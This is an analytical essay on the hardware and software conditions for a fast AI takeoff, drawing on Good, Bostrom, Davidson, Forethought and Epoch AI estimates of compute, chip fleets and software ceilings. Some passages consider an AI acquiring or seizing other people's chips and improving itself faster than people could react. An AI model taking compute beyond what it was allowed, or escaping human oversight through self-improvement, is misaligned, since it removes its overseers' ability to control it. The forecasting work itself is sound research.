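# What a fast AI takeoff would need: more chips, better chips, or much better algorithms

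## Fast takeoff and the three sources of effective compute

A fast AI takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or less. Researchers who think one is possible usually point to a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research build better AI systems, which then do the research better still. If the transition took weeks rather than decades, people would have to rely on plans they had already made, because there would be no time to pass laws and test safeguards.

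Hardware may limit the loop. AI systems run on specialised chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. If the stock of chips stays fixed, all improvement has to come from software. Software here means everything that improves AI except computing hardware: algorithms, training data, post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one) and ways of running a model. A fast takeoff on fixed hardware therefore needs software with much room left to improve, and AI that can find the improvements without more chips to experiment on. If either is missing, the AI must also be able to get hold of existing chips quickly or speed up the design and manufacture of new ones.

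### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's ratio

The mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a baby, and a small percentage more to reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, explain to it how its own parts work, and have it design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, and guessed the date as 1978.

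*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that a machine that refused to design its own replacement could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". He also thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He did not distinguish between the gain from a better design and the gain from a bigger machine.

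The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or, in the notation of Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*,

dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom expected O to climb steeply after a "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

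Benthall, a critic of Bostrom's argument, worked out how intelligence grows if O = αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance, R, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, because the system makes the easy discoveries first and must then search harder for the rest, dI/dt approaches a constant and intelligence grows only linearly. Benthall wrote that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom did expect diminishing returns from public health, drugs and eventually emulated brains, though he thought recalcitrance would probably stay low for AI.

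*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, summarises how he reached that view by considering algorithms, content and hardware separately. The recalcitrance of algorithms is hard to judge, but it could be very low if researchers lack only one last insight. Content, meaning what the system knows, could be easy to add because a smart AI could read the whole internet fast. Hardware could also be easy to add, because a project could buy orders of magnitude more of it (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). A reader commenting on the guide objected that developers would surely use up these easy gains on the way to human-level AI. The objection has held up well for content, because developers trained language models on much of the public internet long before those models could do a researcher's job. It is less clear whether the objection holds for hardware. That depends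 on whether the first human-level AI leaves a hardware overhang, a large stock of existing chips that it could use at once.

Another difficulty with Bostrom's ratio, which Benthall noted, is that its terms have no units. The same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, as when someone plots a quantity and then its logarithm, so any argument about the speed of takeoff needs something that people can count.

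### Measuring the speed of takeoff

Bostrom measured takeoff by the calendar time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. Superintelligence here means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The definition above, "months or less", covers his fast range and the quicker part of his moderate range.

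In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson estimated the length of an earlier period. It begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing capacity for AI to replace everyone doing those tasks. AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output at the start of this period. By the end, it matches human professionals at all cognitive tasks, which is about where Bostrom's period begins.

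Davidson estimated the length of a takeoff from how much more effective compute developers need to train the 100% AI than the 20% AI, and how quickly they would gain it. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. His best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, with one to eight plausible. To estimate how quickly developers would close it, he simulated an economy in which investment rises and AI automates a growing share of research. Across many runs, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post, Davidson gave his own odds: about 10% for a takeoff of under three months and 25% for under a year. These odds depend heavily on how much computation human-level AI takes to train. When he cut his central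 estimate of that computation by a factor of 100,000, his odds of a takeoff in under a year rose from 25% to 40%. Davidson guessed that the later stretch, the one Bostrom timed, would take less than a year, mainly because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

Nobody will be able to say exactly when either period starts or ends, and the two men timed different things. Using a rate avoids both problems, so from here on, speed means the number of years of progress, at recent rates, made in one year.

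The baseline comes from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year. One year of progress is therefore one order of magnitude (OOM). A developer who gains three OOMs in a year makes three years of progress in one, and a developer who gains them in three months is progressing at a rate of twelve years per year. Forethought's figures imply that about three OOMs separate successive generations of OpenAI's GPT models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. The essay also considers effective compute that doubles about once a day, which would be about a hundred years of progress per year, but presents this as a theoretical limit, not a forecast.

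This measure also has problems. "Recent" has to refer to a stated period, or the baseline will rise as progress speeds up and hide the acceleration. An OOM of effective compute may also increase capability more at some levels than at others.

### Compute and its uses

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed.

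AI developers use training compute to produce a final model, experiment compute to test research ideas, often by training many smaller models, and inference compute to run trained models for customers or their own staff. All three can draw on the same chips, so a chip that is serving customers is unavailable for experiments. Training a model can take far more compute than using it once. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP (a one followed by ten zeros) to label a picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

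Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e in early 2026. Developers rent much of their capacity, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates what companies use separately from what they own. H100e also measures arithmetic better than it measures usefulness. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold.

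### Three factors and three ways to grow

Effective compute is a product:

effective compute = number of chips × performance per chip × software efficiency

Multiplying the first two factors gives physical computation per second, and multiplying that by running time gives the total. Software efficiency compares how much computation old and new software need for the same performance. If new software needs a tenth as much, it is ten times as efficient, and each FLOP counts for ten. Davidson wrote the same product as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent. The total is the same, but some gains fall under different factors. If chips get cheaper but not faster, the gain appears as more FLOP per dollar in Davidson's version and as more chips for the same money in the version above.

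Suppose a developer starts with 100,000 chips, each equal to one H100, and then doubles each factor in turn.

| Step | Chips | H100e per chip | Software efficiency | Effective compute (H100e at the original software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Twice as many chips | 200,000 | 1 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Chips twice as fast | 200,000 | 2 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Software twice as efficient | 200,000 | 2 | 2 | 800,000 |

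The eightfold gain is about 0.9 OOMs, or eleven months of progress at the baseline rate. If the developer made all three changes in a single month, progress that month would be about eleven times the baseline rate. If the chips stayed the same, software efficiency alone would have to rise eightfold to match this. A gain of three OOMs on fixed hardware would require a thousandfold rise in efficiency, or about ten doublings.

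A takeoff can therefore draw on more chips, better chips or better algorithms, each of which raises one factor of effective compute. A developer can increase its number of chips by buying, renting or seizing existing ones, which raises its share but not the world's total. Factories can also make new chips, which raises the total. Better chip designs raise performance per chip, and better software raises efficiency. Bostrom's categories fit the same scheme if we split his hardware into number and performance, and merge his algorithms and content into software.

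Forethought estimated that the main delay in improving software is about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Turning new chip technology into working chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Arguments for a fast takeoff therefore rely heavily on software, while feedback loops in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them usually feature in slower scenarios.

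Treating all software progress as a multiplier on compute assumes, as Davidson openly stated, that some amount of compute, however vast, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. If the old methods cannot produce some abilities at any scale, no multiplier describes the gain from methods that can. Software progress also does not always benefit every use of compute. A trick that halves the compute needed to run a model lets a developer run twice as many copies, but it may not reduce the compute needed to train the next model.

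### Two benchmarks from the brain

One rough standard for how much computation intelligence needs is the amount it takes to run a human brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, giving most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He considered 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s a plausible range. He thought 1e15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s would be needed. The central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is about the peak speed of a single H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

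Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "lightly". They are estimates of how much compute would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. The most efficient way of doing the brain's work might need far less. The estimates also leave out memory and the speed at which data moves around a machine, and a shortfall in either can leave a fast chip idle. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists other researchers' published estimates, which range from 1e12 to 1e28, a spread of sixteen OOMs.

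The other benchmark is the amount of computation a human brain performs while learning, which Forethought puts at about 1e24 FLOP. That is what a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in thirty years, or about 1e9 seconds. This figure will help later in judging the software ceiling, the greatest efficiency that AI software could reach on given hardware. Developers had passed 1e24 FLOP by 2023, when Davidson cited a training run of 3e24 FLOP, but the resulting systems were still far below the level of a human professional in most work.

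The learning figure is at least as uncertain as the running figure it is based on. Carlsmith's plausible range alone puts it anywhere from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. The learning figure also leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain structure a newborn starts with. A developer who trains a model from scratch has to supply the equivalent through design or additional computation.

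## When a fast takeoff needs an extra capability

A short argument leads from limited hardware to the need for an extra capability:

1. An AI far more capable than humans needs many more OOMs of effective compute than the first human-level AI.
2. The first human-level AI already uses most of the hardware its developer has.
3. Better software cannot supply the missing OOMs on that hardware in the time available.
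4. So a fast takeoff needs new hardware, which the AI or its developer must acquire or invent quickly.

The conclusion follows by simple addition. The factors of effective compute multiply, so their OOMs add. Let G be the number of OOMs between human-level AI and far more capable AI. In the time available, the developer can gain H OOMs from hardware that it has but the AI does not yet use, S from better software and N from new hardware. A takeoff in that time requires

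H + S + N ≥ G

The premises are that G is large, H is near zero and S is well below G, so N must cover the difference. If G is six OOMs, about two generations of GPT models, and the developer finds half an OOM of spare hardware (H) and two OOMs of software improvements (S), new hardware (N) must supply the other 3.5 OOMs, a roughly 3,000-fold increase. Existing chips could not provide that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's share of the world's operating AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025, so acquiring every other AI chip in the world would have gained OpenAI only about one OOM.

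### How much compute greater ability needs

The case for a large G rests on how ability has grown with compute in the past. A summary of David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* lists chess, Go, protein folding, and predicting weather and oil reserves as fields where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, also points out that transistor counts rose 33-millionfold in fifty years without making computers 33 million times as intelligent. An online essay, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, generalizes the pattern into a rule that each equal step in intelligence requires the same number of additional OOMs, and that the chance of success at any given task follows an S-shaped curve as intelligence rises.

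But a small gain on a test can be a large gain in practice. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, gives a deliberately cartoonish example. Ten times the compute takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on some test, exactly on trend. But the smaller model can plan only a day ahead and writes news articles, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run companies. Here G is one OOM. An S-shaped curve allows the same thing, because a task can go from nearly impossible to routine over a fairly narrow range of compute.

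This objection makes G uncertain but does not show that it is small. The project noted that almost all the evidence on scaling concerns test scores, and that good evidence on usefulness might not arrive until AI is much closer to human level. Estimates for the range above human level are even less reliable. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* is one attempt, and its author called it more speculative and confusing than his usual work.

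A single missing insight could also produce a large jump in capability with no extra compute. The project's example is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain. An emulation that was 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. But completing it would be a software gain, which raises S without changing G, so it counts against the premise about software.

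### Hardware overhang

With a large hardware overhang, the developer of the first human-level AI could run many copies of it at once, run it faster or make it bigger. The premise that human-level AI already uses most of its developer's hardware would then be false.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a popular argument that cheap hardware would soon exceed the brain's processing power and the right software would follow within two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. In a blog post about the paper, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg doubted that software follows hardware so readily. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He suspected a serial bottleneck, in which each idea has to wait for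 the results of the last, so ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot achieve as much as a thousand people working for ten.

The takeoff then depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware is last, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford to run it. They have little computing power left for more copies, so hardware growth limits the explosion that follows. If software is last, hardware keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas, and when they find them they can run a huge number of copies at once. Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available by then may be able to run the finished AI far faster than a human thinks.

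AI development since then looks more like the hardware-limited case. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay, objected that developers would use up the easy hardware gains on the way to human-level AI, and the market supports this. Few useful chips are sitting idle, and Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

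A busy chip can still change jobs, though, and training a model occupies far more chips than running one copy of it. By a standard approximation, training takes about 6 FLOP for each token of training data and each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If a developer trains a model on D tokens over T seconds, the same chips can afterwards run about

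3D / (T × v)

copies, each handling v tokens per second. The number of parameters cancels out. With ten trillion tokens, a hundred days of training and ten tokens per second, the answer is about 350,000 copies. The true number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training it.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, another online essay, calls this gap the training/inference asymmetry and notes that it widens with scale. A developer who uses a hundred times as much compute for training will typically train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, and can then run ten times as many copies on the machines used for training.

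Even the training run uses less of the hardware than the premise suggests. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI could in principle have put all its R&D compute into one run, which would have given that run about ten times as much compute. But it could have made that gain only once, and it would have had to stop its experiments.

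So the premise is roughly true of a developer's whole operation but false of a single copy. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project thought that the ability to run so many copies would not by itself make a discontinuity likely, which it defined as a very large and sudden rise in capability above the previous trend. If AI approaches human level gradually, each generation can use a little more of the available hardware, and the overhang shrinks. Developers in 2026 already fill their chips with AI agents that do parts of a person's job. When the first human-level AI arrives, its copies will replace those agents, so the jump will be the difference in value between the two generations. An overhang matters much more if ability leaps for some other reason, such as the discovery of a missing insight, because the new system can then use all the spare hardware at once.

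The project also distinguished discontinuities from intelligence explosions. By its reading, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expected both. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected an explosion without a discontinuity, and the economist Robin Hanson expected neither. Someone who doesn't expect a sudden jump can therefore still expect a fast takeoff if the copies are good at improving software.

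### Counting the copies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H100 performs at most about 2e15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so the fleet had a peak of about 3.4e21 FLOP/s. If a human-equivalent AI needs 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the fleet could run about 3.4 million copies of it with every chip working at peak speed all the time.

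No fleet does that. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) assumed 5–30% utilization for running models. OpenAI also split its compute about evenly between running models and research in 2025. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and keeps the others unchanged.

| Assumption | Copies |
|---|---|
| 1.7 million H100e at 2e15 FLOP/s, 1e15 FLOP/s per copy, full utilization | 3.4 million |
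| 16-bit arithmetic, which halves each chip's speed | 1.7 million |
| 30% utilization | 1 million |
| 5% utilization | 170,000 |
| 5% utilization, with half the chips kept for research | 85,000 |
| 1e13 FLOP/s per copy, the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 340 million |
| 1e17 FLOP/s per copy, the high end of that range | 34,000 |
| 1e21 FLOP/s per copy, which Carlsmith thought less than 10% likely to be too little | 3 |

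The computing power needed to run each copy matters far more than anything about the chips, and the brain may be a poor guide to it. Epoch AI therefore based its 2025 estimate on tokens. OpenAI then had about 480,000 H100e for running models, enough for GPT-5 to produce roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, according to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. That implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get an estimate of seven million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The brain method gives about 100,000 for the same chips.

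These were workers only on the tasks that GPT-5 could do. The count also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) measured alongside FLOP/s. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) started from the world's projected supply of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027. It estimated that the chips built with that memory could run enough of the most capable agents, working day and night, to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. On a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents at once.

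The first human-level AI may cost much more to run than the agents of 2026. Developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it think for longer, so an AI might first match top researchers only by using an enormous amount of computation on each problem. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computation as in the base case, OpenAI's 3.4 million copies would fall to 3,400, fewer than the roughly 10,000 people that Epoch AI thought the leading AI companies employed. That limit might not last long, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, a thousandfold drop would take less than three years.

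### Are more copies a greater ability?

A million copies of a competent researcher are not equivalent to one researcher a million times as clever. If research has the serial bottleneck that Sandberg described, extra copies soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. The essay on backfire risks makes a rough allowance for this, with a hundred times as many copies producing only ten times as much research.

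Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes the objection further. Copies of an AI researcher use the same chips as experiments do, and experiments are the bottleneck in research. If the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, a sensible developer would run no copies and use the chips for experiments instead.

This seems too strong. A developer can run many copies without giving up many experiments. In the *Compute Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario, a leading company uses 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed. Those figures depend on large software gains earlier in the scenario, but if the share is that small, the developer would lose little by running the copies. Even with ideas no better than a human's, the copies could also make up for the compute they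 use if they caught bugs or stopped failing experiments sooner.

Running an AI faster helps more with the serial bottleneck than running more copies of it. At fifty times human speed, an AI could do ten years of thinking in about ten weeks. Experiments do not speed up by the same amount, however, and according to the 2018 critique, some algorithms gain little from extra chips because their steps have to happen in order. More copies and faster thinking therefore let a developer do more, but they make a takeoff fast only if the extra thinking produces better software.

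### Whether software can close the gap

The premise about software matters most, but it is in tension with the premise about hardware. Reaching human level takes a certain amount of effective compute, so a developer who gets there with ten times as much hardware needs software only a tenth as efficient. That leaves one more order of magnitude of possible software improvement before the ceiling. Someone who is more confident that the first human-level AI will use all of its developer's chips should therefore expect its software to have more room to improve.

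In the backfire essay's toy model of this trade-off, the peak speed of the takeoff rose from 24 to 52 OOMs a year when developers raised their investment three times as fast beforehand. They reached takeoff with more of the possible software gains still unused, and their larger training runs let them run more AI copies to look for those gains. The essay presents the numbers as illustrative because many of the inputs were arbitrary, but the direction of the effect is plausible. The amount of computation a brain uses to learn also suggests there is room for improvement.

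A defender of the premise can grant all this and reply that the AI would not find the improvements in time, because research needs experiments and experiments need chips. Each round of improvement also has to speed up the next enough to offset new ideas getting harder to find, which is the condition that r is above 1. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, one standard economic formula implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold without extra chips.

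A thirtyfold limit would still allow a very fast takeoff, with up to thirty years of software progress in one year for as long as there are improvements left to find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* used a range of two to 32 times for the initial speed-up from fully automating AI research, with a median of eight. Defending the premise requires a limit much lower than thirtyfold, a low ceiling on software improvements, or a short deadline.

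### Three imaginary AIs

Some extreme cases help to separate these conditions.

Suppose first that a single copy of a human-level AI fills every AI chip in the world, about 16 million H100e at the end of 2025. At peak speed it uses 3.2e22 FLOP/s, about thirty million times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, so its software could very probably be improved a great deal. But this does not produce a fast takeoff, because the AI adds only one researcher to a field that employs thousands, and there are no more chips for it to acquire. Running 10,000 copies would require four more OOMs of effective compute, or about four years of progress at the baseline rate.

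If the AI runs on one H100, OpenAI could have run 1.7 million copies of it at the end of 2025 on the chips it already had. If training the AI took all of those chips, the developer could use the spare hardware to run more copies, and perhaps to run them faster, but any greater ability would have to come from the research those copies do. If training also took only one chip, the developer could train a successor with over a million times as much compute, or six OOMs more. That is enough to cover the whole gap in the earlier example without new software or chips.

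The first version of this case is more plausible than it sounds. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less on several benchmarks. The version in which training takes only one chip would need a sudden insight that nobody had used at scale, because a developer with a million chips would normally have tried using them.

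Finally, if an AI's algorithms are already optimal, so that S is zero, and it fills its developer's chips, every further gain has to come from hardware. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or half an OOM. A developer whose chips grew at that rate would make progress at half the baseline speed, slower than before human-level AI arrived. To go much faster, the AI would have to take over other people's chips or transform chipmaking. But if the optimal AI both learned and runs on one chip, its developer can still scale it up by six OOMs. Optimal algorithms therefore rule out a fast takeoff on fixed hardware only if there is also no overhang.

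### How the time available changes the answer

A takeoff that happens within days can use only software and chips that are already running. Most software gains are also too slow, because training a new leading model takes about three months. That leaves better ways of running the existing model, small amounts of further training, and moving chips from one job to another. A gain of three OOMs in a week would mean more than 150 years' worth of progress per year. It is hard to see where such a gain would come from without a very large overhang or an insight that doesn't require retraining.

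The argument for an extra capability is strongest when a takeoff lasts only a few months. In that time, a developer can train one or two new models, and some new hardware can arrive. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were in operation. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But switching on all the chips that had been sold and were not yet running would have raised the world's capacity by only a quarter, or 0.1 OOMs, which is less than the roughly 0.13 OOMs that ordinary growth adds in three months. If the gap is three OOMs, almost all of it must come from software, spare hardware or other people's chips.

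At the recent rate, the world's computing capacity would grow by a factor of about 36, or 1.6 OOMs, in three years without any help from AI. AI that improved chip design or sped up factory construction could add to this. According to the 2018 critique, the infrastructure a superintelligence needs would take many years or even decades to build, since someone has to produce the materials and machines and get the permits. This is a good objection to a takeoff in days, which the critique was addressing, but a weaker objection to a takeoff over several years.

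With that much time, adding up software and hardware gains as if they were independent also becomes misleading. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project described a case in which neither could sustain an explosion alone. Better software designs better chips, the chips run more and faster AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software again. Each round includes designing, making and installing a new generation of chips, so the first few rounds would probably take years.

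## How far current algorithms are from the best possible

There must be a ceiling on how efficient AI software can become, because no program will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. How far the first human-level AI's software is below that ceiling determines the largest possible value of S, the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) that better software can supply. A high ceiling does not guarantee a fast takeoff, since researchers may take decades to get near it.

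Nobody has measured how far current algorithms are from the best possible. The best-known estimates are based on a comparison of AI training with human learning and a guess about how much better than a brain a learner could be.

### More from the same compute, or the same from less

Better software can produce the same ability with less compute (downward improvement) or more ability with the same compute (upward improvement). Suppose a human-level AI takes 1e28 FLOP to train. If better software could train an equally capable AI with 1e24 FLOP, there were four orders of magnitude of room downward. If better software could use 1e28 FLOP to train an AI that would take the old software 1e32 FLOP, there were four orders of magnitude of room upward.

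The two distances are equal if better software multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, but often it doesn't. For example, a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by searching every possible game. A few rules could play just as well and run thousands of times faster, but no software could play better, so the only possible improvement is to use less compute. The opposite can happen with a scale-dependent innovation, a software improvement whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. Such an innovation might make a 1e28 FLOP training run a hundred times as effective but do nothing for a 1e22 FLOP run.

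Downward room lets a developer get the same capability with less compute, and so train faster or run more copies. The developer needs upward room to build an AI that is far more capable. Downward room is much easier to observe, because anyone can check that a small new model matches a large old one. Nobody can train a model with today's software and 1e40 FLOP to see what a better program would have to match.

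### From AI training to human learning

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude (OOMs). They took about 1e24 FLOP as the compute a human brain uses to learn. They assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2, which meant training it with 1e29 FLOP. If a FLOP in training is treated as equivalent to one in the brain, GPT-6 would need five OOMs more compute than a person to learn as much. They then added 4 to 12 OOMs for how far software could surpass the brain, which gave a total of 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13. They expected gains other than more efficient training to raise this somewhat.

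OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but 1e29 FLOP was probably much too high an estimate of its training compute. All the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, running for a hundred days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would perform about 6e27 FLOP.

Davidson and Tom Houlden used a lower figure later in 2025, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated how much room for improvement will remain when AI can fully automate AI research. They assumed that training this AI takes 1e28 FLOP and that, when running, it does as well as a human expert with the same compute. That puts it 4 OOMs behind human learning, a gap they widened to a range of 2 to 6 because both numbers are so uncertain. They also lowered their estimate of the possible gains beyond the brain to 4 to 10 OOMs. The new total is 6 to 16 OOMs, with each OOM equal to a year of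 progress at the baseline rate. The two estimates share most of their reasoning, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

Even the low end would be a big change. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), GPT-4 used 100,000 to 1 million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, or about 10 million times when counting improvements made after the main training run. GPT-2 could barely write coherently, while GPT-4 could answer questions fluently on almost any subject. Six orders of magnitude would be roughly another step of that size, starting from an AI that already matches human researchers.

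The comparison with human learning is the firmer half of the estimate, because brains do learn with the compute they have, however much that is. But the comparison is complicated by breadth, as well as by uncertainty about the brain's FLOP and the head start that evolution gives a newborn. A person learns one or two professions and a few languages, while a large model learns something of nearly all of them. If the AI's training covered the equivalent of a hundred human educations, the gap per education would be two OOMs instead of four. That may understate the gap, since the AI might need all that breadth just to match one expert.

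The comparison with the brain estimates how much less compute could produce the same ability. Davidson and Houlden add this estimate to other gains, and use the total to judge how much more ability the same compute could produce. That is valid only if the brain's advantage persists at 1e28 FLOP, ten thousand times what any brain has used to learn. It might persist, but no experiment on people could show that it does.

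### Improving on the brain

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which a learner could be more efficient than a person, and guess a factor for each.

| Source of gain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of a given size | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better data | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
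| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better learning rules | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| All seven multiplied together | about 7,000 to 9e13 | about 4–14 |

The first three concern what people learn from. First, people do not live long enough to take in as much data as their brains could use. Davidson and Houlden apply a formula from AI research, discussed below, to this claim. Second, a machine learning expert spends at most eight hours a day studying the field, and far less on average over a lifetime, because they also learn about subjects like poetry and history. Third, most of what people study is poorly explained. A gifted teacher who prepares carefully can speed up learning a great deal, and an AI could go further by writing lessons that demonstrate better-than-human work.

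The brain's physical constraints include slow signals, which prevent distant parts from working together quickly. Transformers (the design behind nearly all large language models) can reuse the same set of connection strengths in several places, which brains cannot do. Each connection in the brain also adjusts using only nearby information, while AI training can adjust an entire network at once to reduce its errors. But chips have constraints too, such as slow access to memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together.

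People differ greatly in ability, and Davidson and Houlden think that combining all the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They also expect that learning rules better than the brain's are possible, because evolution searches blindly and makes mistakes, such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The brain's learning rules also have to fit in the genome, which holds at most about 1e9 bits, while an AI could write much longer ones. Copies of an AI could also coordinate by sharing their internal states directly, whereas people rely on language.

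Davidson and Houlden thought that 14 OOMs seemed extremely high and that they might have counted some gains twice, so they cut the top of the range to 10. For example, a better textbook is also a more relevant one, and some people are more able than others partly because their brains have better learning rules. Coordination makes a team more productive, but it does not obviously reduce the compute needed to train any one member. They chose the size of the cut by judgement. Both ends of the range are also extreme because they require all seven factors to be at their lowest or highest together.

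Another problem with multiplying these gains by the brain's lead is that current AI already has several of them. Developers reuse weights, adjust whole networks at once and train on far more text than anyone could read. If AI has, say, two OOMs of these advantages and is still four OOMs behind the brain, the brain must be about six OOMs ahead in some other respect. To reach the estimated ceiling, researchers would have to find out what that is and combine it with everything AI already does better. The two might not be compatible, because slow, local learning could be part of what makes brains so efficient.

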